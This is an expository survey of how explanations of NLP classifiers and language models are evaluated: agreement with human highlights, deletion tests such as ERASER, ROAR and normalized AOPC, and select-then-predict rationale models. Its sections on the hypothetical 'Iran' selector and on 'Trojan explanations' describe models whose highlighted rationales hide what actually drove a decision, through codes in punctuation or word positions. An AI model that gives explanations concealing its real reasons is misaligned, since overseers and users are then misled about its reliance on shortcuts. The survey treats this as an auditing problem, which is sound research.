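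A system wrongly classifies a review as negative because "Iran" often appeared in negative reviews. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the answer to positive. But people rarely give a country as their reason for calling a review negative, so the system's selector, which chooses the words the predictor sees, has learned to pass on "disappointed" instead. Highlighting "disappointed" is accurate in a narrow sense, since it was the only word the predictor saw. But a reader would conclude that the system had made an innocent mistake about that word and would not learn that "Iran" affected the answer.

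The example is hypothetical, but it supports a more general argument about incentives. People explain things for many reasons, including to teach and to justify themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right, but training for plausibility rewards persuasion. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather the system showed its steps and let the user decide whether those steps make sense.

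Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, extend the argument to trust. A colleague who explains a decision sensibly has usually made a sensible decision. An explanation system optimised for plausibility breaks this link, because it produces equally sensible explanations for right and wrong answers. Users who notice this will stop trusting the model even when it is right. The rest will accept its errors, so the person and the model together will do no better than the model alone.

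Jin and colleagues also object to optimising for plausibility when the explanations are already faithful. Making them more human-like while keeping them faithful means forcing the model to use human reasons, which could make it less accurate. Their position paper reports no experiments, but it draws on their earlier study of neurosurgeons who used heatmaps to grade brain tumours. The doctors preferred heatmaps that missed important regions to heatmaps that included regions they considered irrelevant, because they found the extra regions confusing. That preference is understandable in a busy doctor, but it is a bad basis for a benchmark because a shortcut would show up in those extra regions.

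### Where human marks are still useful

The main reply comes from Pinto and Paquette (2024), who argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible. They say it must also be plausible, because people can't understand an explanation that makes no sense to them. Their example of an implausible explanation is that a model predicts a student is disengaged because the student did well on a problem.

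Pinto and Paquette also write that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model, such as overfitting. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework, because evidence of a fault is very useful to anyone fixing the model, and they list finding bugs among the reasons researchers want explanations.

Jin and colleagues separate the form of an explanation from its content. They want explanations in human "language" but not necessarily in human "words". "Posting" was an implausible reason for the newsgroup classifier's answers, but anyone can understand the claim that the classifier relied on it. A heatmap over a patch of healthy tissue is much harder to understand, because it doesn't show what about the tissue mattered. The remedy is to describe that feature, not to move the highlight to the tumour.

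Agreement is also a fair test of the model once the method is known to be faithful. If a separate test shows that q is 0.8, an agreement of 0.72 implies that p is 0.72 / 0.8, or 0.9. A developer could compare two classifiers this way and choose the one that relies on proper evidence more often. This works only if the method is as accurate on shortcut inputs as on ordinary ones. Method D is correct on 81% of inputs and has an agreement of 0.91, so the same division would give an impossible p of 1.12.

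For some tasks, the goal is to find the evidence. Someone checking a medical claim against a trial report of several thousand words may just want the sentence with the result. A system that returns that sentence has succeeded, so a medical professional's highlight is a reasonable answer key. Jin and colleagues accept this use, which they call localisation. They ask researchers to report the score as the model's performance on a task and to stop presenting it as evidence that an explanation is good.

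They also keep plausibility as an intermediate step, proposing to compute how well each explanation agrees with human marks and then measure whether low agreement predicts something the user wants to know, such as whether an answer is wrong. They cite a measure by Adebayo and colleagues that checks whether low agreement indicates a spurious correlation.

This changes the ranking in the 100-input example. The perfectly faithful method disagrees with people on exactly the 10 inputs where the model used a shortcut, so its mismatches flag every shortcut with no false alarms. The method that copies human marks never disagrees with them, so it gives no warning. The human highlights are the same as before, but the benchmark now rewards a method for departing from them when the model used a shortcut. Its builders therefore need to know which 10 inputs those are, and they can't learn that from the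 highlights.

### Whether the two properties move together

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations would matter little in practice if faithful explanations were usually plausible too. Researchers could then measure agreement with people, which is easy, and expect explanations that score well to be faithful.

*ICE* (2026) tests this across individual inputs. It measures how much an attribution method's top 20% of words overlap with human highlights from e-SNLI, then correlates this overlap with a faithfulness score based on interventions on the input. For language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation was always between -0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 inputs per model, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, so a weak relationship could still exist. Even a correlation of that size would be far too weak for one measure to replace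 the other.

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) reports a similar result across models. It compares agreement with human highlights against circuit retention, a measure of how well a small part of the network, called a circuit, preserves the model's behaviour. RoBERTa models had some of the highest agreement scores but often had weak circuit retention, while several BERT models showed the opposite pattern. However, circuit retention reflects how a model is organised internally, and a model without a neat circuit could still have accurate attribution scores.

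There is some evidence, however, that faithfulness and plausibility can improve together when one kind of explanation is better than another. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites work by Fayyaz and colleagues, who found that feature attributions were both more faithful and closer to human highlights than explanations obtained by prompting a language model.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports a trade-off. One chapter, first published in 2025, compares three explanation formats on tasks that involve two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it. The formats highlight single words, pairs of words with one from each text, or pairs of phrases. Sun ran 12 comparisons of the formats, one for each combination of three attribution techniques, two models (BERT and BART) and two datasets (SNLI and FEVER).

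Pairs of phrases agreed with human marks better than single words did in all 12 comparisons. They did worse on comprehensiveness, a test that deletes the top-scored words and, in Sun's version, counts how often the prediction changes. Single words did best on this test in 7 comparisons and word pairs in the other 5. Sun attributes the phrase pairs' lower scores to the surrounding words that phrases include, which make the highlight easier to read but contribute nothing to the prediction.

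The random baselines suggest that much of the agreement with people comes from the format. On FEVER, randomly chosen phrase pairs scored 67.5 out of 100 with BERT and 69.5 with BART, while every single-word explanation scored between 52 and 61. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, single words chosen by an attribution technique agreed with people less than random single words did. The reference for FEVER also came from annotated pairs, because nobody had marked single words. These results do show a trade-off between formats, but they are weak evidence that a more faithful method would look less plausible in the same format.

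The trade-off also depends on the faithfulness test. Phrase pairs did best in 7 of the 12 comparisons on sufficiency, which keeps only the top-scored words and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. By that measure, the more plausible format was usually also more faithful. Shanklin and colleagues describe this kind of disagreement between faithfulness tests, so any claim about how plausibility relates to faithfulness has to be tied to a specific test.

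Sun found a second trade-off in written explanations of why a fact-checking model was uncertain. One version of the system steered the model's attention towards phrase pairs that an attribution technique had extracted, and the other only mentioned those pairs in the prompt. Steering produced more faithful explanations, but people rated the explanations from the prompt-only version as more helpful.

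### Training models to match highlights

Some developers go further and use human highlights during training, an approach known as rationale regularisation. The effect depends on which part of the system they train. *UNIREX* (2021), which presents a framework for training for faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy together, points out that adding an explanation system after a classifier is trained can't affect the classifier's accuracy. It can't affect the classifier's reliance on shortcuts either, whereas training the classifier itself could change both.

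A recent example comes from Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on HateXplain to label posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Their main aim was to reduce differences in agreement between posts about different demographic groups. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures the model's errors, and theirs has three parts:

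L = L_task + 0.2 · L_rat + 0.5 · L_adv

L_task penalises wrong labels. L_adv comes from an extra component that guesses which group a post is about, and training pushes the rest of the network to make that guess harder. L_rat compares the network with the human highlights:

L_rat = −(1/T) Σₜ [rₜ log r̂ₜ + (1 − rₜ) log(1 − r̂ₜ)]

Here T is the number of words, rₜ is 1 if people marked word t and 0 if they didn't, and r̂ₜ is the network's estimated probability that they did.

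Separate output layers produce the estimate r̂ₜ and the label. The two layers share the network beneath them, so learning to predict highlights may change how the classifier works. But L_rat doesn't require the label to depend on the marked words. The network could learn to predict what people would mark and still base its labels on something else.

Talukdar and colleagues trained versions with and without each part, then compared attribution scores for the classifier's labels with the human marks.

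| Training | Accuracy | AUPRC, Integrated Gradients | AUPRC, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.748 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Labels and highlights | 0.756 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Labels and adversarial part | 0.759 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The improvements from highlights are small, and the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its appendix gives an AUPRC of 0.55 for Integrated Gradients and 0.48 for SHAP when the adversarial part has no weight, which should be the same setting as "labels and highlights". By those figures, training on highlights made almost no difference to agreement. Talukdar and colleagues also list only one random seed, so it is unclear whether a gain of 0.03 would appear again in a second training run.

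They measured agreement but not reliance, and they warn readers not to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Suppose a classifier calls a post hateful mainly because it names a religious group. After training on highlights, the attribution scores might move from the group's name to an insult beside it. To find out whether the classifier had changed as well, someone would have to swap the group's name for another, before and after the training, and compare how much the output shifted. If it shifted just as much afterwards, the classifier would still rely on the group's name, but the attribution scores would no longer show it.

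*REFER* (2023) measured both plausibility and faithfulness in a system that learns to select words and predict labels at the same time. Versions trained only for plausibility still scored well on faithfulness, so training on highlights doesn't have to produce misleading explanations. But the experiments also showed a slight negative correlation between the two properties. A developer who trains on highlights therefore still needs to test faithfulness separately. A rise in agreement after such training is especially weak evidence of faithfulness, because the developer trained for agreement.

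## Deletion tests and the choices inside them

A deletion test uses the model's own behaviour to check an attribution method. The tester removes the words the method ranked highest, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. If the model's confidence in its answer drops, the method found words the model relied on, even if a person would not consider them important.

DeYoung and colleagues built two such tests into ERASER, alongside its human highlights. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to the label it chose for the full text, and let R be the words that the attribution method picked. Then

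comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means removing the words hurt the prediction. Somewhat confusingly, a low sufficiency score is also good, because it means the words alone were enough to preserve the prediction.

In the invented Netflix review, the probability starts at 0.95. Deleting Method A's words, "beautiful" and "moving", lowers it to 0.80, and keeping only those words lowers it to 0.45. Deleting Method B's words, "Netflix" and "beautiful", lowers it to 0.35, and keeping only those words lowers it to 0.90.

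| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 against human highlights (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.05 |

So the ranking reverses. A wins if people supply the reference and B wins if the classifier does.

Both scores depend on how many words R contains. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results. This average is called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve":

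AOPC = average over k of [f(x) − f(x without the top k%)]

The average film review in ERASER has 774 tokens, so the cut-offs range from about 8 tokens to 387. In e-SNLI, the average example has 16 tokens, so the 1% and 5% cut-offs are both less than one token.

The reversal in the Netflix example also happens with real models. The table shows ERASER's results on three datasets, with agreement measured by AUPRC.

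| Method | Movie Reviews, agreement | Movie Reviews, compr. | CoS-E, agreement | CoS-E, compr. | e-SNLI, agreement | e-SNLI, compr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

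On Movie Reviews and CoS-E, the two references rank the three methods in exactly opposite orders. Attention weights agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. On e-SNLI, though, LIME came first on both references.

### What replaces a deleted word

A tester who deletes a word has to either close the gap or put something in it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of doing this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A tester can cut the word out and shorten the text, substitute a special mask token, set the word's vector to zero, block the network's attention to that position, or average the model's predictions over replacement words that are likely according to a language model.

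Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in each of the five ways and measured accuracy. Since the missing words were identical, any difference in accuracy had to come from the replacement. Using mask tokens or blocking attention reduced accuracy the least. On SST-2, a BERT classifier lost up to 10.45 points more accuracy with zero vectors than with mask tokens, and averaging over likely words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option.

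That advice is hard to follow with newer models. Models that generate text usually weren't trained with a mask token, and *ICE* reports that masking made GPT-2's outputs degenerate. Its experiments instead compare deleting words with replacing them with words from other examples. *ICE* scores each attribution method by its win rate, the share of random word sets that preserve the prediction less well than the method's top 20% of words. A method no better than chance scores about 50%.

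For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention had a win rate of 86.4% when words were cut and 42.6% when they were replaced, the largest gap in the study. Gradients scored about 83% either way. Someone who tested only by cutting words would therefore choose attention, even though it did worse than random under replacement. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, attention scored 77% under both operations. Cutting tended to give higher scores than replacement on short texts and lower ones on long reviews, probably because removing 80% of the words from a long review badly damages it.

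Replacement has a fault of its own, which is that the new words carry meaning. If "Netflix" gives way to a word the classifier also likes, the output will barely move. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid picking a single substitute. They compare the probability of the model's response r given the prompt p with its average over every word v that could stand at position i:

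Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / Σᵥ P(r | p with v at i) · P(v | rest of p) ]

The model itself supplies the probability of each substitute. This keeps the text ordinary, but the score now measures how much a word mattered compared with the substitutes the model rates as likely. A word that the context makes nearly certain therefore gets a score near zero.

### How many words, and which output

One version of ERASER's test sets the number of deleted words to the average length of the human highlights in each dataset. The result therefore depends partly on human judgement, which the test was supposed to avoid. If people mark two words per review and a classifier relies on six, even the best possible explanation is tested on only two of the six.

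The number of words a test keeps can change which method scores higher. In *ICE*'s German sentiment experiments with GPT-2, gradients had a higher win rate than attention (54.5% to 47.2%) when the test kept the top 10% of words. When it kept the top 50%, attention had the higher win rate (66.6% to 42.0%).

The tester also has to choose what to measure. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 is large by DeYoung and colleagues' measure but does not count under Sun's, which records only changes of label. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) test language models such as Llama 3.1 by the probability of the correct next token. When the model is wrong, explaining that probability is different from explaining why the model gave its answer.

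They also delete words only from the passage or review. Otherwise the test could delete parts of the unfinished sentence just before the answer, and the broken grammar would disrupt the model's prediction. Nguyen makes this a general rule for generative models: evaluators must state which parts of the input the test may change, then re-score the exact output that the attribution was meant to explain. When Nguyen followed the rule for single next tokens, deleting words in order of their scores beat random orders for 91% of the tokens tested.

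A random comparison like Nguyen's should be standard, because a raw score is easy to misread. In one *ICE* test, which removed steps from models' written reasoning, one model's comprehensiveness was 0.86. That looks excellent, but the chosen steps beat only 20% of random ones, because removing almost any steps did that much damage. In the experiments that cut words from English texts, the chosen words did worse than random words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method.

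### Text unlike anything in training

A review with half its words missing is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the model's training data. The model's confidence may drop because the text is strange, whether or not the missing words mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of each picture's pixels with the average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

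Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes attribution scores for every training and test image, replaces the top-scored pixels, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. A good attribution method should make accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting and found that three common methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy copies of the scores, clearly did better than random.

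"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell early, which would have made the ranking look reasonable. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 had been removed.

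The drawback of ROAR is that it tests a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, the result is harder to interpret. Suppose someone deletes "Netflix" from every review and trains a new classifier. The new classifier can learn from "beautiful" and "moving" instead and may do just as well. Method B would then get little credit for finding the word that the original classifier relied on most. This problem is especially likely with shortcuts, because the proper evidence often predicts the same labels.

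ROAR can also give better scores to attribution maps that contain less information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a small mathematical example in which the label is the result of the first of two coin tosses. An attribution map that depends on the model points to the first toss half the time and to the second toss the other half. A map that always points to the first toss contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because deleting the first toss always deletes the label.

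The same thing happened with real images. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the network, since the blur uses only the map. Yet one kind of blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 74. ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark, had the same bias. This is probably because blurring the map leads the test to remove solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. When pixels were removed from bird photographs without using any information about the network, accuracy after retraining was 28% for a random rectangle covering half the image and 71% for the same number of scattered pixels.

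### Training the model for the test

Hase and colleagues reject the usual out-of-distribution objection. They argue that a given trained model's output changed because someone replaced the words, and that a model familiar with the damaged text would be a different model. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, whereas its response to unfamiliar text depends heavily on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights.

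The paper illustrates this with a BERT classifier that labels single words as positive or negative. The deletion test replaces the word with a mask token, so every score depends on the model's output for that token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data. Two classifiers trained on the same words from different random starts could therefore produce different scores.

They make damaged text familiar to the model before the test. During training, each example appears twice, once in full and once with only 5 to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes the same familiarity requirement in its definition of faithfulness and criticizes ordinary perturbation methods for not meeting it.

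The training also made most explanations score worse. On BoolQ, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Hase and colleagues conclude that the higher figure was inflated, because it is easier to find deletions that change a prediction when the model handles the remaining text poorly. That is plausible, but the new models may also have learned to spread their reliance over more words, which would lower the score too.

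An overseer can use this solution only if the developer trains the model that way from the start. Applying it to a copy of a finished model has the same drawback as ROAR, since the copy may rely on different features from the original. *ICE* leaves the model unchanged and varies the replacement instead, arguing that an auditor needs to know about the model people actually use.

### Comparing scores between models

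Suppose one model has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and another 0.90. It is tempting to conclude that the second model's explanations are more faithful. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why this can be wrong, using two models that are plain sums of four features:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

With every feature equal to 1, both models output 1, and anyone can read the correct scores from the equations. Removing f₁'s features one at a time, from most to least important, lowers its output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, and the second scores higher only because f₂ relies mostly on one feature.

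Normalized AOPC corrects for this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words could get, for that model and that input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The perfect explanations of f₁ and f₂ both score 1. Finding the limits takes a lot of computation, because a text of 12 words has about 479 million orderings. Edin and colleagues offer an approximation that builds orderings one word at a time and keeps only the most promising. For BERT and a text of 100 words, this took about a minute on a fast chip. News articles needed a far wider search, perhaps because the classifiers respond to combinations of words.

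On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and about 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but poor for the second. Normalisation sometimes changed the ranking of models completely. On news articles, the correlation between the old and new rankings by comprehensiveness was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same order. Rankings of attribution methods mostly stayed the same, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99, as expected, since normalisation rescales every method's score in the same way on any single input.

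Edin and colleagues found 11 published studies that compared unnormalised scores between models, and they count Hase and colleagues' paper among them. The fall in LIME's score on BoolQ comes from such a comparison. The scores within each model are safer, and so are DeYoung and colleagues' comparisons of methods on the same classifier.

### Softer deletion

Standard deletion also discards the sizes of the attribution scores, using them only to choose which words to delete. If two methods pick the same two words, they get the same comprehensiveness, even if one scores them 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.5 and 0.5. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead remove part of each word by setting randomly chosen numbers in its vector to zero. A word with a score of 0.9 keeps about 90% of its numbers in Soft-NS, the soft version of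 sufficiency, and loses about 90% in Soft-NC, the soft version of comprehensiveness. Both metrics are normalised against an input of all zeros, and higher is better.

Zhao and Aletras compared the tests by measuring how often each one rated a real attribution method's scores above random scores. Soft-NC did so in 52.9% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version, and Soft-NS in 46.2%, compared with 34.9%. The soft tests did better, but a coin toss would get 50%. Ties count as failures, which may explain part of the shortfall. Some of the real methods may also have been no better than random on these models, in which case the test would be right not to rate them higher.

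Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious bias in a later form of these tests, which keeps or removes whole words at random, with probabilities set by their scores. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, so it does well on sufficiency even if it hasn't identified the important words. On IMDb film reviews with Llama 3.1, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores also got the higher result on Soft-NS, the sufficiency measure, at 0.132 against 0.089.

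Their revision makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average comes out right for a text of m words:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Suppose one method scores two words 0.9 and 0.6, and another scores them 0.3 and 0.2. For π = 0.5, the first pair becomes about 0.75 and 0.25, and the second about 0.55 and 0.45. Both methods then keep one word on average, so the test can compare how they divide emphasis between the two words. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

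They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five datasets: IMDb, SST-2, BoolQ, questions about short stories, and Wikipedia biographies. They also introduced their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. These are the average results for some of the methods.

| Method | Soft-NS, Llama | Soft-NC, Llama | Soft-NS, Mistral | Soft-NC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
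| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

Random scores now come last on sufficiency, as they should, but on comprehensiveness they still match or beat some established methods. Huang and Chan present Grad-ELLM as the strongest method on comprehensiveness, but its lead on Llama comes from one dataset, BoolQ, whose scores are several times larger than the others and dominate the average. Without BoolQ, attention and Value Zeroing both average 0.57, and Grad-ELLM averages 0.55. Huang and Chan also tried several settings for how many of the network's layers Grad-ELLM uses, and kept the one that scored best on these same tests.

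The revised test is still an improvement. Its curves show that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept, or removed, more than about half of the text, and a single score would hide this. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed the extra context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either explanation is discouraging for an overseer who hopes to understand a decision by reading five highlighted words.

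### When two words do the same job

A classifier might give a probability of 0.9 if a review contains "superb" or "brilliant", and 0.3 if it contains neither. If a review contains both words, removing either one changes nothing, because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words a score of zero, although they are the only words the classifier uses. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.6.

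Comprehensiveness has the same blind spot if an explanation names only one of them. "Superb" scores 0, the same as "the". Sufficiency distinguishes the two words, since "superb" alone preserves the full 0.9 and "the" alone leaves 0.3. This is a good reason to report both scores.

Redundancy also makes some stricter tests impossible for any explanation to pass. Edin and colleagues discuss one that requires each feature's score to equal the effect of removing it, and the scores of a group to add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Here the two scores would each have to be zero and also add up to 0.6.

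Real inputs contain a lot of redundancy. Hooker and colleagues' networks, for example, recognised objects from a tenth of the pixels. This redundancy can easily hide something an overseer cares about. A CV might reveal an applicant's sex through both a first name and membership of a women's football team. Deleting either one alone might leave a hiring model's output unchanged even if the model uses sex, so an overseer who tested them separately would wrongly clear it.

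### Tests that resemble the methods they grade

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness of ERASER's three methods on six of the seven datasets. This is not surprising, because LIME, like a deletion test, deletes words and observes the output. Edin and colleagues report a standing criticism that each deletion test is in effect an attribution method, so it may measure how closely other methods resemble it.

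Value Zeroing scores a word by zeroing its representation inside the network. Huang and Chan write that, in theory, it should be the upper limit on a deletion test that measures changes in probability. They measured changes in label instead, and Value Zeroing came first on Llama and second to attention on Mistral.

Hase and colleagues searched directly for explanations that score well on the test. Their simplest search tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. When both methods ran the model about 1,000 times per explanation, this random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Another search, which improves a set by swapping words, beat LIME on comprehensiveness on BoolQ, scoring 0.73 to LIME's 0.52.

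Whether searching for the words that score best is cheating depends on what the overseer wants to know. If the overseer wants to know which words would change the model's answer when masked, the search is a legitimate way to find them, even though it resembles the test. Hase and colleagues accept optimising the scores for models trained on masked text. For other models, the search may only find the deletions that confuse the model most. A fairer test would use a different kind of deletion from the one the method used. For example, if LIME masked words to compute its scores, the tester could replace words instead and check whether the ranking holds.

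### What deletion can show an overseer

Deletion tests give full credit for a feature that no annotator would mark, even if nobody suspected it beforehand. This is their great advantage over human highlights. Method B scores 0.60 because deleting "Netflix" changes the classifier's output.

An overseer can use the test without an attribution method by deleting the words that people marked. In the Netflix review, removing "beautiful" and "moving" leaves the probability at 0.80. The classifier still classifies the review as positive without the evidence a person would give, so its prediction must depend on something else. That could be harmless, such as praise that the annotators missed. But the overseer now knows which review to examine, and can remove the remaining words in groups until the probability falls.

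A large drop is better evidence about a word's importance than a small one. If deleting "Netflix" halves the probability, replacing it with "television" does the same, and deleting other single words does not, then the classifier relies on "Netflix" in that review. If the probability doesn't change, the word may be irrelevant, or another word may support the same prediction. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that a language model may also reproduce an answer from memory after the passage containing it is deleted.

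As with agreement scores, a shortcut that the model uses on one input in 100 hardly changes the average deletion score. An overseer would learn more from the individual inputs where deleting the highlighted words made little difference to the model's output.

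## Rationales the model produces itself

Deletion tests need many extra runs of the model, and their results depend on how the tester deletes features. A benchmark could instead use a rationale the model produces itself as its reference, which takes less compute. Some classifiers select a few words from the input before they choose a label, and language models can write explanations of their answers.

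### Selecting words before predicting

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the best-known design in 2016. As Brinner and Zarrieß recount in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), it has the two parts described earlier, a selector and a predictor that sees only the selected words. In the notation of Jacovi and Goldberg, the whole system is

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

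where m_s(x) is a list of ones and zeros, one per word, and ⊙ blanks out every word with a zero. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, write the usual training goal as maximising the average of

log p(y | x_S) − λ|S|

The first term rewards the correct label y, and the second penalizes each word in the selection S by a small amount λ. The selector learns to pick whatever words help the predictor, since it has no marked words to copy.

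This looks faithful by design because the words left out can't reach the predictor. If the selector passes only "beautiful" and "moving" from the invented Netflix review to the predictor, "Netflix" can't have affected the predictor's calculation. No attribution method offers that certainty. A developer could also tell whether an error came from selecting the wrong words or from making a wrong prediction from the right ones.

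The guarantee doesn't cover the selector, though, which still reads the whole review. "Netflix" can therefore affect which words it picks, just as "Iran" did in Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier example. They also imagine a long, mixed review of a book holder, from which the selector passes only the word "nice" to the predictor. The predictor can hardly choose anything except "positive", and the highlight doesn't show how the selector dealt with the complaints about the price and the clamps.

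### Trojan explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg call a more extreme failure a Trojan explanation, in which the selection carries the answer in a way that readers would not expect. For example, if every review contains one comma and one full stop, a selector that always picks one adjective and one punctuation mark could encode the answer in which mark it picks.

| Review | Selected | Label |
|---|---|---|
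| The plot is thin, the jokes are old. | "thin" and the comma | negative |
| The plot is clever, the jokes are new. | "clever" and the full stop | positive |

During training, the selector and predictor have learned a code in which a comma means negative and a full stop means positive. A reader sees a sensible adjective beside each label and ignores the punctuation, but the predictor would output "positive" if given "thin" and a full stop. The selector has to classify the review before it can choose the punctuation mark, so it determines the label, which could depend on anything in the review.

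A sufficiency test doesn't expose the code, because the predictor only ever had the selected words, and they reproduce the label perfectly. Running the predictor separately and deleting the selected items one at a time would expose it, because removing "clever" wouldn't change the prediction.

A selector could also encode the label without punctuation, by highlighting the beginning of the text for one label and the end for another, or by varying the number of words it highlights. To test whether real selections carry such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict each system's decision from only the positions of the selected words. It was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design on IMDb film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing, and 54% of the time for FRESH, a later design that trains the selector and predictor separately. Counts of punctuation, capital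 letters and selected words were also slightly predictive. For Lei and colleagues' design, they predicted 58% of the IMDb decisions, compared with 51% when the counts came from the full text.

Jacovi and Goldberg say that this does not prove the predictors use a code. A selector that uses no code could leave the same traces if, for example, reviewers tend to put praise at the end and complaints at the start. But the experiment shows that the information is available to a predictor, which is enough to undermine the guarantee.

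Some designs make codes harder to learn. Brinner and Zarrieß describe a 2019 system by Yu and colleagues, in which an extra network learns to predict the label from the leftover words and the selector learns to make it fail. That would discourage the punctuation code, because a leftover full stop reveals that the selector took the comma. But there are endless possible codes, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that designers can model them all explicitly.

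They fix this by having the predictor label the full text first. The selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same label, and the system checks that they do. Because the label is already set, the selection can't influence it. This order also doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas Lei and colleagues' design made 22% more errors on IMDb than a comparable classifier that read the full text.

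If the classifier in the Netflix example labels a review "positive" when the score is above 0.5, "beautiful" and "moving" together reach only 0.45 and fail the check, while "Netflix" alone reaches 0.80 and passes. If the base were instead 0.36 and "Netflix" added 0.44, the total would still be 0.95, but "beautiful" and "moving" would reach 0.51 and pass, even though together they add only 0.15. Jacovi and Goldberg promise only that the selected words support the label, but an overseer would also need to know what the selection leaves out.

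### A rationale for each word a language model writes

A language model predicts one word after another, and each prediction needs its own selection. Vafa and colleagues point out that training a selector and predictor for this would take far too much computation. Instead, they take an existing model and look for the smallest set of earlier words from which it would still predict the same next word. As in Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy, the prediction comes before the selection.

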